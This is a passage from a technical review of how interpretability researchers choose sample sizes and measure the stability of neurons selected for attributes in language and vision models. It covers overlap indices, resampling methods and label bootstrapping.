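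The variance of a neuron's average score gives a rough estimate of the overlap between two separate subsets of problems. The difference between a neuron's average over *n* problems and its average over all 378 has a variance proportional to 1/*n* − 1/378. For two separate subsets of *n* problems, the variance of the difference is proportional to 2/*n*. With 100 problems these values are 0.0074 and 0.02, so the typical difference between separate subsets is √(0.02/0.0074) = 1.65 times as large. The number of neurons that cross the cutoff grows roughly in proportion. About 10% of the selected MLP neurons changed between 100 problems and 378, so about 16% would change between two separate sets of 100. This lowers the estimated Jaccard index from 0.82 to about 0.72 for MLP neurons, and from 0.93 to 0.89 for attention neurons. Wang and colleagues drew the subsets only once, so another draw could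 also give a different overlap.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared each sample size with the previous one instead of with a fixed reference. They were looking for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models, so they used no labelled attribute. They ran the same text through two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match.

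One study increased the text from 1,000 tokens to 100 million, and the overlap between results at successive sizes rose. The main experiments used 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and computing time. With that much text, matching the study's largest models, which have about 30 billion parameters, takes about a day on eight GPUs.

Comparing results from successive sample sizes tests the smaller sample more than the larger one. If each sample is ten times the size of the last, nearly all the error in the comparison comes from the smaller one. A high overlap between the results from 1 million and 10 million tokens would mainly be evidence that 1 million was enough.

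Dravid and colleagues ran a similar test on image models, using between 1 and 50,000 generated images to match neurons in a model that generates images with neurons in one that recognises them. By 50,000 images, the number of matches had levelled off and the overlap between the sets of matches at successive sample sizes was close to 1. This stability applies only to images from the same source. When they matched two recognition models on real photographs and then on generated images, the two sets of matches had a Jaccard index of only about 0.8, even with 25,000 to 50,000 images.

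### When the effect stops growing

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may care more about the effect of switching neurons off than about which neurons are selected. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, chose their sample size by this effect. They asked four models that accept speech to classify clips as angry, fearful, happy, sad or neutral. Using only the clips a model classified correctly, they calculated the share of tokens on which each neuron was active for each emotion. A neuron's score is the gap between its highest and second-highest shares. For each emotion, they kept the top 0.5% of neurons.

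One study varied the number of speech clips per emotion used to select neurons, then measured how well the models recognised emotions after an intervention on those neurons. In both English and Mandarin, the effect levelled off beyond about 50 clips per emotion, so all later experiments used 50. The study concluded that the range of languages, rather than the number of clips, limits how well the neurons transfer to other languages.

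A curve can look flat because the test is too coarse to detect further gains. Each emotion had at most 150 test clips, so the accuracy averaged over five emotions has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points. Comparing two selections on the same clips reduces this error, but a gain of about one point from using more than 50 clips could still go unnoticed.

The choice of 50 is also less well supported outside the two languages tested, which all four models were designed to support. In other languages, the models sometimes classified fewer than 50 clips correctly. MiniCPM-o-4.5 recognised only 36 fearful clips in total, with none in Arabic or Polish. Zhao and colleagues kept such cases, partly because the effect levels off at about 50. But a plateau above 50 doesn't show that fewer than 50 are enough, and they acknowledge that the results for fear in this model are less reliable.

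The selected neurons may still change after the effect levels off, because different neurons can produce similar effects. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons separately from speech in eight languages, and the Jaccard index between the sets from two languages was mostly below 0.10. In one of the models, Kimi-Audio, switching off the neurons selected for an emotion reduced recognition of that emotion by 13 to 14 percentage points more than switching off neurons selected for other emotions. The difference, averaged over 12 test languages, was in this range whether the neurons were selected from English, Italian or Urdu speech.

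Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much noise remained with 50 clips. They split each neuron's response to emotions into a part common to all languages and a part specific to one language, and estimated that sampling noise accounted for only 13–22% of the raw variation in the language-specific part. But their calculation treats every token as an independent observation. If tokens from the same clip had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect formula implies that clips of about 35 to 70 tokens would make the noise 5 to 8 times larger, enough to account for all of that variation. Some of the differences they attribute to language could therefore come from having only 50 clips.

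Besides measuring overlap, Wang and colleagues suppressed the top 1% of filtered MLP neurons in each layer for each sample size and calculated their index of specificity, which compares the damage to programming with the damage to other abilities. The index did not rise steadily at small and medium sizes, and it was highest with all 378 problems, both for RACE and for the plain mean. The overlap results suggest that 100 or 200 problems are nearly enough, but the index results don't suggest that even 378 are enough.

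One reason may be that the neurons near the cutoff have a large effect. When neurons were selected using all 378 problems, suppressing the top 0.75% of MLP neurons in each layer left accuracy on MBPP+ at 34%, while suppressing the top 1% left it at 3%. The last 24 or so neurons per layer therefore accounted for about 31 points, and they are also the neurons most likely to change when the problems change. The index is also noisy because it divides by the damage to other abilities, which is often close to zero.

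Scoring all 378 problems took less than ten minutes on one GPU, so there was little to gain from stopping at 100. The supply of suitable inputs is often a bigger obstacle than the time needed to run the model.

### When a neuron's label settles

Yan and colleagues tested how the number of images affects the search for the attribute that best fits a neuron. They used CLIP-Dissect, which compares a neuron's activations on a set of images with how well each candidate word matches those images, as measured by a second model, CLIP. They labelled neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection covering 1,000 categories.

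| Images | Label for neuron 2 | Label for neuron 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | merchandising | python |
| 1,000 | slogan | sculpture |
| 10,000 | signage | reptiles |
| 50,000 | signage | python |

Neuron 2 seems to have settled by 10,000 images. Neuron 20 had the same label at the smallest and largest sizes but different ones in between, so a researcher who tried only 100 and 50,000 images would have concluded that 100 were enough. If the 100 images were a random sample, there was only about a 10% chance that a given ImageNet category appeared among them, so the first "python" may have been luck. The change from "reptiles" to "python" is much smaller than the change from "sculpture" to "reptiles", but both count equally in a test that checks only for identical labels.

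Yan and colleagues present the two neurons as examples of labels becoming more accurate with more data. Two examples can't show how often labels change, or how many images are enough for most neurons.

Dravid and colleagues varied the number of top images used to judge whether a neuron responds to one thing. They showed GPT-5.4 the 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 images that most activated a neuron, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons that passed fell as the number of images grew, and began to level off at about 20. This is expected if a few images often share some feature by chance. The gap in pass rate between neurons with a match in another model and those without was similar at every size, so comparing groups of neurons took fewer images than judging a single neuron.

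They also checked whether 20 images were enough to predict a neuron's behaviour. After seeing the top 20, GPT-5.4 was given ten new images, five ranked just below the top 20 and five from the lower half, and had to pick out the ones that activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Four prompts and 100 million tokens

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the smallest sample, four prompts per model, to look for neurons that are highly active whatever a language model is doing. The prompts covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, with one prompt for each. They ranked neurons by their average activation over the whole response, ignoring its sign, and kept those that ranked near the top for all four prompts. They then switched off more and more of these neurons, starting with the highest-ranked,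 until the model stopped working.

Ji and colleagues call the resulting neurons keystone neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 30 of them out of about 1.2 million, a total that is large because they count every row or column of the model's weight matrices as a neuron, including those in attention modules. In the instruction-tuned version, switching off 90 keystone neurons reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero.

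To test stability, they repeated the search with five groups of prompts that did not overlap. The average Jaccard index between groups ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across 19 models. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.87, so two groups typically shared about 28 of the 30 neurons. Unlike the RACE figures, these are not inflated by shared data, but all five groups covered the same four kinds of task.

Four prompts were enough because these neurons' activations are high and vary little from token to token. For the same reason, they track no attribute. A neuron that is equally active on French and English can't be a French neuron. A search for French neurons has to measure the difference in activation between the two languages, which is usually much smaller than the activation itself. These neurons are one reason to filter a selection against general text, as RACE does.

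In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the largest sample, 100 million tokens, to look for neurons that activate on the same inputs in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. They correlated each neuron with the neurons in the other models and, as a baseline, with random mixtures of those neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed.

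They used 100 million tokens but don't report testing how many were needed. That was probably far more than necessary for most neurons. With normally distributed activations, the standard error of a correlation *r* over *n* independent observations is about (1 − *r*²)/√*n*. Even if clustering made the 100 million tokens worth only 1 million independent ones, a correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.00075, which is tiny compared with the threshold of 0.5. The extra tokens help mainly with rarely active neurons, since a neuron that fires on one token in a million fires only about 100 times in the whole sample.

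### Why the numbers differ so much

| Study | Target | Sample sizes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Neurons active on every task | 4 prompts | Overlap between separate groups of prompts | 0.74 to 0.97 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Emotions in speech | Varying numbers of clips per emotion | Effect of intervening on the neurons | Levelled off at about 50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Programming | 10 to 378 problems | Overlap with the full set, top 1% | 0.82 (MLP) and 0.93 (attention) at 100 |
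| Wang and colleagues | Programming | Up to 378 problems | Effect of suppressing the neurons | Strongest at 378 |
| Yan and colleagues | Labels for image neurons | 100 to 50,000 images | Same label | One of two neurons settled by 10,000 |
| Dravid and colleagues | Matches between image models | 1 to 50,000 images | Overlap with the previous size | Close to 1 at 50,000 |
| Dravid and colleagues | Matches between language models | 1,000 to 100 million tokens | Overlap with the previous size | Rose with size, 10 million chosen |
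| Gurnee and colleagues | Matches between GPT-2 models | 100 million tokens | None | Not tested |

The published input counts vary partly because studies count different units. The 100 programming problems in the RACE test contain about 26,000 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues' 50 clips per emotion make 250 clips per language, each with many tokens. Neither the number of tokens nor the number of prompts is the right figure to compare across studies. If tokens within a problem had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 26,000 tokens would be worth about 960 independent observations.

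The base rate of useful examples matters more. Zhao and colleagues had recordings labelled by emotion, so they could collect 50 examples of each directly. Dravid and colleagues had no labels and had to find the inputs that activate each neuron in ordinary text. If a neuron fires on one token in 100,000, finding 50 examples takes about 5 million tokens. The two studies may therefore need similar numbers of useful examples, although one counted its inputs in tens and the other in millions.

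A simulation by Dravid and colleagues fits this explanation. They created simulated neurons that responded to some degree on every input, and matched them in the same way as the real ones. With only 1,000 inputs, the number of matches grew with network size at close to the predicted rate. They measured how many neurons matched, but not whether the same neurons matched each time.

Another factor is how far a neuron's true average is from the cutoff for selection. Suppose it is above the cutoff by *g* standard deviations of the neuron's responses. For the measured average to be above the cutoff with 95% probability, the researcher needs about (1.64/*g*)² independent inputs:

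| Distance above the cutoff, *g* | Independent inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 27,000 |

Keystone neurons are probably near the top of this table. In most searches, the selected set contains some neurons from every row, so a few inputs are enough to find part of the set, but finding the last few neurons takes thousands.

The size of the set also matters, because a larger set usually has a smaller share of its neurons close to the cutoff. With 10 problems, the top 10% of MLP neurons in the RACE test had an overlap of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the top 1%. The modest overlaps that Cavus and colleagues found with ten neurons or fewer fit the same pattern. Matching neurons between models is the extreme case, because each neuron has only one closest match among hundreds of thousands of candidates. Dravid and colleagues also set no minimum correlation, so a pair can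 qualify when its correlation is barely higher than the next candidate's.

Whether overlap or effect is the right measure depends on the claim. To claim that particular neurons track an attribute, a researcher needs a selection that stays the same when the inputs change, which a levelling-off in the effect doesn't establish. If the claim is that suppressing a set of neurons removes an ability, the effect must be stable on held-out inputs, but another sample could have produced a different set.

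## Measuring agreement across inputs

The overlaps reported so far mostly compare two sets of neurons. A researcher who searches separately on each of several prompts gets a set for each one, and can summarise how well the sets agree in several ways. These methods can give widely different results for the same sets.

### Four prompts and ten neurons

Suppose four prompts share an attribute, and a search selects four neurons for each:

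| Prompt | Selected neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | a, b, e, f |
| 3 | a, c, g, h |
| 4 | a, b, i, j |

Neuron a comes up for all four prompts, b for three, c for two, and the other seven for one each.

The simplest measure is intersection over union, the same ratio as the IoU score but applied to sets of neurons. It divides the number of neurons that appear in all the sets by the number that appear in at least one. Here only neuron a appears in all the sets and ten neurons appear in at least one, so the result is 1/10, or 0.10.

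If the search misses a neuron for just one input, that neuron drops out of the numerator. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) therefore relaxed the measure in *Knowledge Localization*, where they compared the neurons found for different wordings of a question about the same fact. They count every neuron found for more than one wording. Here that includes a, b and c, which gives 0.30.

A third option is to average the Jaccard index over all pairs of prompts. Four of the six pairs share two of six distinct neurons, for an index of 0.33. The other two pairs (prompts 2 and 3, and prompts 3 and 4) share only neuron a, out of seven distinct neurons, for an index of 0.14. The mean is 0.27.

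Researchers who need a list of neurons can instead keep those that come up for a minimum share of the prompts. A 70% minimum keeps a (100%) and b (75%) and drops c (50%). This rule is coarse with few prompts. With four prompts, 70% means at least three, but with three prompts it means all of them.

### What happens as prompts are added

Adding a prompt can never raise intersection over union, because a new prompt can only remove neurons from the intersection and add neurons to the union. A fifth prompt that selected a, b, c and d would leave the measure at 0.10, and one that selected b, c, d and e would reduce it to 0, where it would stay however many prompts followed.

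The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case where 100 neurons track an attribute, the search finds each with probability 0.8 on any prompt, independently, and it never selects any other neuron.

| Prompts | Intersection over union | Share found more than once | Mean pairwise Jaccard | Neurons kept by the 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 82 |
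| 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 88 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 91 |

The neurons and the search are the same in every row, yet intersection over union falls from 0.67 to 0.01. A study with four prompts that reports 0.41 and a study with ten that reports 0.11 may therefore have found equally consistent neurons. To compare the studies, researchers can calculate intersection over union for each of the 210 ways to choose four of the ten prompts, then compare the average with 0.41.

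The share of neurons found more than once also depends on the number of prompts, and can rise or fall as prompts are added. It rises in the table because the search never selects an unrelated neuron. In the first example, a fifth prompt that selected a and three new neurons would lower it from 0.30 to 0.23. A threshold on this share is therefore a fair way to separate consistent facts from inconsistent ones only if every fact has the same number of wordings.

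The mean pairwise Jaccard index does not drift in this way, because the number of prompts doesn't affect how each pair is compared. Adding prompts only makes the average more precise.

### Correcting for chance

Two sets can also overlap by chance. Two sets of *s* neurons drawn at random from *N* share *s*²/*N* neurons on average, because each neuron in the first set has a chance of *s*/*N* of being in the second. For two sets of ten out of 348,160 neurons, the average is about 0.0003, so chance explains almost none of the overlap that Cavus and colleagues found between their small sets.

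Chance matters much more when the selection is large. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods*, who study which species live in the same places, derived the Jaccard index to expect from two unrelated sets that contain shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all the candidates:

expected Jaccard index = *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)

The Jaccard index expected by chance is subtracted from the observed index. The chance value is close to 0 for two sets that each contain 1% of the neurons, but it is 0.25 if each contains 40.5%, the share of neurons in one layer that passed the threshold in *DPN-LE*.

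Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, rescales the overlap instead, so that identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0 on average:

index = (shared neurons − *s*²/*N*) / (*s* − *s*²/*N*)

If the four prompts' neurons come from a layer of 1,000, the overlap expected by chance is 16/1,000 = 0.016. A pair that shares two neurons scores 1.984/3.984 = 0.50, a pair that shares one scores 0.25, and the average over the six pairs is 0.41. If the layer has only the ten neurons a to j, the expected overlap is 1.6. The two scores fall to 0.17 and −0.25 and the average falls to 0.03, so the four selections agree hardly more than random ones would.

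Without the correction for chance, larger sets look more stable. Two sets of nine neurons drawn at random from the same ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.82. Chance overlap also slightly inflates the scores of the larger selections in the RACE test. With ten problems, the sets shared about 73% of their neurons for the top 1% of MLP neurons and 80% for the top 10%. Their scores on Kuncheva's index are 0.73 and 0.78, so chance accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the two selection sizes.

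The correction assumes that the search is equally likely to select any neuron when no neuron is tied to the attribute. In a real network, some neurons are highly active on every input, like the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found, and a search based on activation strength may select them for any attribute. A stricter baseline is the overlap between the neurons that the same method selects for two unrelated attributes.

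### Why a tiny overlap can be significant

The value *s*²/*N* is the mean of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of every possible overlap between two random sets of fixed size:

probability of sharing exactly *o* neurons = C(*s*, *o*) × C(*N* − *s*, *s* − *o*) / C(*N*, *s*)

C(*s*, *o*) is the number of ways to choose *o* neurons from *s*. The *p*-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed overlap and all larger ones. For two sets of four neurons out of 1,000, it is 0.00007 if they share two neurons and 0.016 if they share one. Prompts 2 and 3 share only neuron a, and their overlap is significant at the usual 5% level.

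With larger sets, a statistically significant overlap means even less. Suppose two prompts each select 1,000 of 348,160 neurons, and 20 neurons appear in both sets. The expected overlap by chance is about 2.9 neurons, and the probability of 20 or more is about 3 in 100 billion. Yet 98% of the neurons in each set are missing from the other, and the Jaccard index is 0.01. The test shows only that the overlap is probably not due to chance, which is much weaker than showing that the two prompts use the same neurons.

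The *p*-value will also be too small if groups of neurons behave alike, because the search tends to select or miss a whole group at once, while the formula counts each member as separate evidence.

Selecting neurons by a threshold, unlike taking the top 1%, produces sets whose sizes vary from one prompt to the next. Chung and colleagues allow for this by treating each set's size as random. They found an earlier method based on the hypergeometric distribution inaccurate and derived exact and approximate tests for the Jaccard index.

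### Comparing whole rankings

All of these measures depend on a cutoff, so a neuron that moves from rank 97 to rank 98 can count as lost. Rank correlation avoids this by comparing the positions of all *N* neurons in two rankings. For Spearman's version, *d* is the difference between a neuron's two ranks, and without ties the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*N* × (*N*² − 1))

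Spearman's rho is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove that it is the natural measure of stability when researchers combine several rankings by averaging each item's rank.

Spearman's rank correlation can be badly misleading for a search that keeps only the top neurons, because it depends almost entirely on the neurons the search discards. Suppose two prompts rank 1,000 neurons identically, except that the first ten and the next ten have swapped places. The sum of *d*² is 20 × 100 = 2,000 and the correlation is 0.99999, although the two top tens have no neuron in common. If instead the top ten are identical and the other 990 neurons are in random order, the correlation is about 0.03.

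If a ranking has only two levels, selected and not selected, Spearman's correlation equals Kuncheva's index. So for the four prompts and a layer of 1,000 neurons, the correlation also averages 0.41.

### A measure for sets of different sizes

Kuncheva's index requires sets of equal size, which rules out most selections by threshold. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, looked for a measure without this restriction. They drew up five requirements:

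- It has a value for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
- It falls whenever the selection of individual features becomes more variable.
- Its limits don't depend on the number of features.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and always then.
- Its expected value for random selections is constant.

None of the 15 measures they found in earlier work met all five. The Jaccard index fails only the last.

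Their own measure starts from how often each neuron comes up. If a neuron is in a share *f* of *M* sets, the variance of its selection is *M*/(*M* − 1) × *f*(1 − *f*), which is zero for a neuron that is always or never selected. With *k* as the average set size:

stability = 1 − (mean variance over all *N* neurons) / ((*k*/*N*) × (1 − *k*/*N*))

The denominator is the mean variance expected if every set were random. In the example, *M* is 4. The variance is 0 for neuron a, 0.25 for b, 0.33 for c and 0.25 for each of the seven others, which adds up to 2.33. With 1,000 neurons, the mean variance is 0.00233, so the stability is 1 − 0.00233/0.00398 = 0.41. This matches Kuncheva's index, and Nogueira and colleagues prove that the two always match when all the sets have the same size. Their formula is also faster for many sets because it uses only the selection counts instead of comparing every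 pair.

The measure also equals Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for how well several raters agree. Here each prompt counts as a rater, and each neuron is rated "selected" or "not selected". Nogueira and colleagues used this equivalence to derive confidence intervals. In the example, the 95% interval is 0.33 to 0.50, but the formula is an approximation for large *M*, and there are only four prompts.

They also borrow a scale from the work on raters, in which values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and above 0.75 are excellent. The example just reaches the middle category. These cutoffs are conventions for judging agreement among people and weren't chosen with neurons in mind.

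To find out how to choose features when stability is low, Kuncheva ran a feature search ten times on each of ten datasets and compared two methods. One added up each feature's ranks across the ten runs, and the other kept the run with the lowest error. Combining the runs tended to work better when the stability index was at least 0.5, and keeping the best single run tended to work better below that. This rule held in 8 of the 10 datasets, and Kuncheva calls the experiment exploratory.

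The aim there was to build an accurate classifier. When the aim is to find which neurons track an attribute, keeping the run with the best score brings back the problem of selecting by luck. Kuncheva's other suggestion, to select nothing when stability is low, suits that aim better.

### Selection frequency under resampling

A researcher with one dataset and no separate groups of prompts can still measure how often each neuron comes up, by repeating the search on random parts of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, made this into a method that works with almost any search:

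1. Draw a random half of the inputs, without repeats.
2. Run the search on that half and record which neurons it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the neurons selected in at least a share π of the halves. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report similar results for any π between about 0.6 and 0.9.

They also proved a limit on the number of mistakes. If the search selects *q* of the *N* neurons on an average half, then:

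expected number of unrelated neurons kept ≤ *q*² / ((2π − 1) × *N*)

If the search treats all unrelated neurons alike and does no worse than guessing, it selects any given unrelated neuron on a random half of the inputs with probability at most *q*/*N*. If the researcher splits the inputs into two halves, the halves are independent, so the search selects that neuron on both with probability at most (*q*/*N*)².

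Third, a neuron that appears in a share π of all halves must appear in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. For example, if it is missing from 10% of the halves, it is missing from at least one side in at most 20% of the splits, which leaves 80%. Fourth, by Markov's inequality, a share that averages at most (*q*/*N*)² reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most (*q*/*N*)²/(2π − 1). Summing this bound over at most *N* unrelated neurons gives the limit.

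For 348,160 neurons, 100 selected per half and π = 0.9, the limit is 10,000 / (0.8 × 348,160) = 0.04 unrelated neurons. The limit stays below one as long as the search selects no more than 527 neurons per half. It does not depend on the number of inputs. With too few inputs, the halves select different neurons and hardly any neuron passes, so the researcher misses neurons tied to the attribute but still keeps few unrelated ones.

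Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 bacterial samples, each with the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate at which the bacteria produced vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so any shuffled gene the method selected was a mistake. A standard regression, tuned on held-out samples, selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly. When they also varied the penalty on each gene at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

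The weak point is the assumption that the search treats all unrelated neurons alike. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption is stronger than one would wish, and it probably fails in neural networks, because an unrelated neuron that is correlated with a related one is much more likely to be selected than a neuron that is nearly always inactive.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumption. They run the search on both halves of each random split, and their limit holds for any number of splits, whereas the original proof covers only the average over all possible halves. In exchange, it counts something different. They call a neuron a low-probability selection if the search picks it on a random half with probability at most θ, and they prove that:

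low-probability neurons kept ≤ θ / (2π − 1) × low-probability neurons selected on one half

In Shah and Samworth's example, the search selects 50 of 1,000 variables, θ is the average selection probability of 0.05, and π is 0.6. The average number of low-probability variables the method keeps is then at most a quarter of the average number that a single search on half the data selects. The limit can be tighter if the selection frequencies follow a distribution with a single peak, as they did in their simulations. With 50 splits and π = 0.75, this assumption cuts the limit by about half.

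Resampling also can't rule out the hospital neuron from the X-ray example. It would be selected on nearly every half, so their version treats it as a high-probability selection, and the guarantee doesn't count it as a mistake.

For language models, the researcher has to split the data by prompt, not by token, because the second step of the proof requires the two halves to be independent.

A selection frequency also has its own error, which depends on the number of repeats. With 100 halves, a neuron with a true frequency of 0.9 will usually have a measured frequency between 0.84 and 0.96. Running more repeats can make this error as small as researchers like, but it does not enlarge the dataset.

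*Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits, groups of network components that together carry out a task, and keeps components that survive many random deletions from the dataset. In 40 runs with different random seeds and 1,000 deletions each, the average overlap between two runs' circuits was 0.973 across 100 image classes, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. Since only the seed changed between runs, this shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to average out the randomness of the procedure, but not how much a circuit would change with new images.

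### Bootstrap Explanation

Yan and colleagues apply resampling to the other search, which looks for the attribute that best fits one neuron. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, returns a set of plausible labels instead of one. The researcher chooses the number of resamples *K* and a count *t*, and then:

1. Draws *K* datasets from the probing dataset with replacement, each as large as the original.
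2. Runs the search on each one and records the winning label.
3. Counts how often each label won.
4. Adds labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until together they account for at least *t* of the *K* runs.

Suppose 100 runs for a neuron give "Romance language" 70 times, "French" 20 times, "Italian" 6 times and "Latin" 4 times. With *t* = 95, the first two labels account for 90 runs and the first three for 96, so the set contains "Romance language", "French" and "Italian".

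Shah and Samworth found that bootstrap resamples and random halves give very similar selection frequencies. Meinshausen and Bühlmann chose halves because samples of that size resemble the bootstrap most closely.

Yan and colleagues ran 100 resamples with two labelling methods on three image models. One method was CLIP-Dissect, which was also used in the sample-size test above. The other, NetDissect, compares the parts of an image where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled. The table gives the share of runs in which a neuron received its most frequent label, and the number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over neurons.

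| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Most frequent label, NetDissect | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Labels for 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Labels for 90% of runs, NetDissect | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

On ResNet-50, a single run of CLIP-Dissect on one resample would miss a neuron's most common label about a third of the time. NetDissect was more stable on that model, and Yan and colleagues suggest this may be because it uses information about where in the image a neuron responds. On ConvNeXt-base, NetDissect was the less stable method, and its top label appeared in barely a quarter of the runs. It uses location information on that model too, so location can't be the whole explanation. The stability of a labelling method apparently has to be measured again for each model.

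A stable label may still describe the neuron poorly. The methods also give different kinds of labels. On ResNet-50, NetDissect tended to give concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect gave more abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", and sometimes found labels that NetDissect missed.

The list of candidates also affects the counts. If it contains both "sign" and "signage", the two can split the wins, and the neuron will look unstable even though its meaning has not changed.

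Resampling adds a modest amount of computation, because the researcher records the activations once and reuses them for every resample. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time with a list of 1,198 labels. But with 20,000 labels, the resamples took 349 seconds, longer than the 278 seconds spent recording the activations. Yan and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP-Dissect's score, which is slow to compute.

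### What the coverage guarantee is worth

Yan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label, assuming that this label is on the list and has the lead of at least Δ described earlier. A single run on a fresh dataset then picks the wrong label with probability at most *p*, where *r*(*p*/*N*) = Δ/2 and *N* is now the number of labels.

The formula for the guarantee appears twice in the paper, and the two versions differ. Let *k* be the number of runs whose winning label is in the set. Both versions add up terms from *i* = 0 to *K* − *k* − 1:

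main text: C(*K*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *i*)

appendix: C(*K*, *i*) × (1 − *p*)^*i* × *p*^(*K* − *i*)

With *K* = 100, *k* = 95 and *p* = 0.05, the main text's version gives 0.44 and the appendix's version gives almost 0. Neither version can be the intended one, because if all 100 runs pick the same label, then *k* = *K*, the sum has no terms, and the guaranteed probability is 0 in both versions, even though the neuron is as stable as possible.

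The correct formula takes a few lines to derive. The labels in the set won at least *t* runs between them. If the right label is not in the set, the winner of each of those runs was a wrong label, so at least *t* runs erred. Therefore:

probability that the right label is missing ≤ probability that at least *t* of the *K* runs err

If the runs are independent and each errs with probability at most *p*, the right-hand side is at most the sum from *i* = *t* to *K* of C(*K*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*K* − *i*). The guaranteed coverage is 1 minus this sum. Using *t* also has the advantage that the researcher fixes it in advance, whereas *k* depends on the results.

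For *K* = 100 and *t* = 95, the new limit is very generous. If each run has a 50% chance of error, the probability that the set omits the right label is below 10⁻²². Even with a 90% chance of error, the set contains the right label with a probability of 94%, because a label expected to win ten runs rarely wins five or fewer.

Those figures are too optimistic because the resamples all come from one probing dataset and so are not independent trials. If that dataset contains few pictures of snakes, nearly all of its resamples will also contain few, and a neuron for snakes may get the wrong label in all 100 runs.

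The guarantee can be repaired by treating the two sources of error separately. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, the score is accuracy, the right label leads by 0.1 and the dataset has 7,600 inputs. A run can err only if some label's score on the resample is 0.05 or more away from its true value. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound:

- The scores on the dataset are all within 0.0264 of the true scores, with a probability of 95%.
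- The scores on any one resample are all within 0.0234 of the scores on the dataset, with a probability of at least 50%.

The two distances add up to less than 0.05, so if the dataset is good, each run is wrong at most half the time. Once the dataset is fixed, the resamples are independent, so the chance that 95 or more of them are wrong is negligible. The set contains the right label with a probability of about 95%. The remaining 5% is the risk that the dataset is misleading, which more resamples can't reduce.

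Under the same assumptions, however, a single search on 2,120 inputs finds the right label with 95% probability. The repaired theorem therefore needs about three and a half times as many inputs to guarantee a set that contains the right label as the original needs to guarantee the label itself. Bootstrap Explanation is more useful on datasets too small for either guarantee, where the counts show which labels are the leading candidates and how close they are.

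## When different wording or data points to different neurons

If every prompt in a dataset has the same form, drawing a new dataset of the same kind can't show whether the selected neurons still respond when someone phrases the question differently. Much of the evidence on this comes from searches for neurons tied to facts, because people can state one fact in many ways.

### Neurons that several wordings share

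Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that make BERT state a particular fact, which they called knowledge neurons. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The sentences came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation (a type of fact, such as a country's capital). They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with an average of 8.6 templates per relation.

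Their search has three steps:

1. For every prompt, score each feed-forward neuron by its contribution to the probability of the correct answer.
2. Keep the neurons whose score is more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
3. Take all the prompts for one fact, and keep the neurons that passed step 2 for more than a certain share of them.

The scoring method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation from 0 to its actual value *a* in 20 equal steps. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how fast the answer's probability changes with the activation:

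score = *a* × average of the 20 gradients

Step 3 is meant to remove neurons that respond to the grammar or vocabulary of one wording. Dai and colleagues assume that the neurons for the fact itself are identified for every wording, and that the wording-specific neurons aren't if the wordings are diverse enough.

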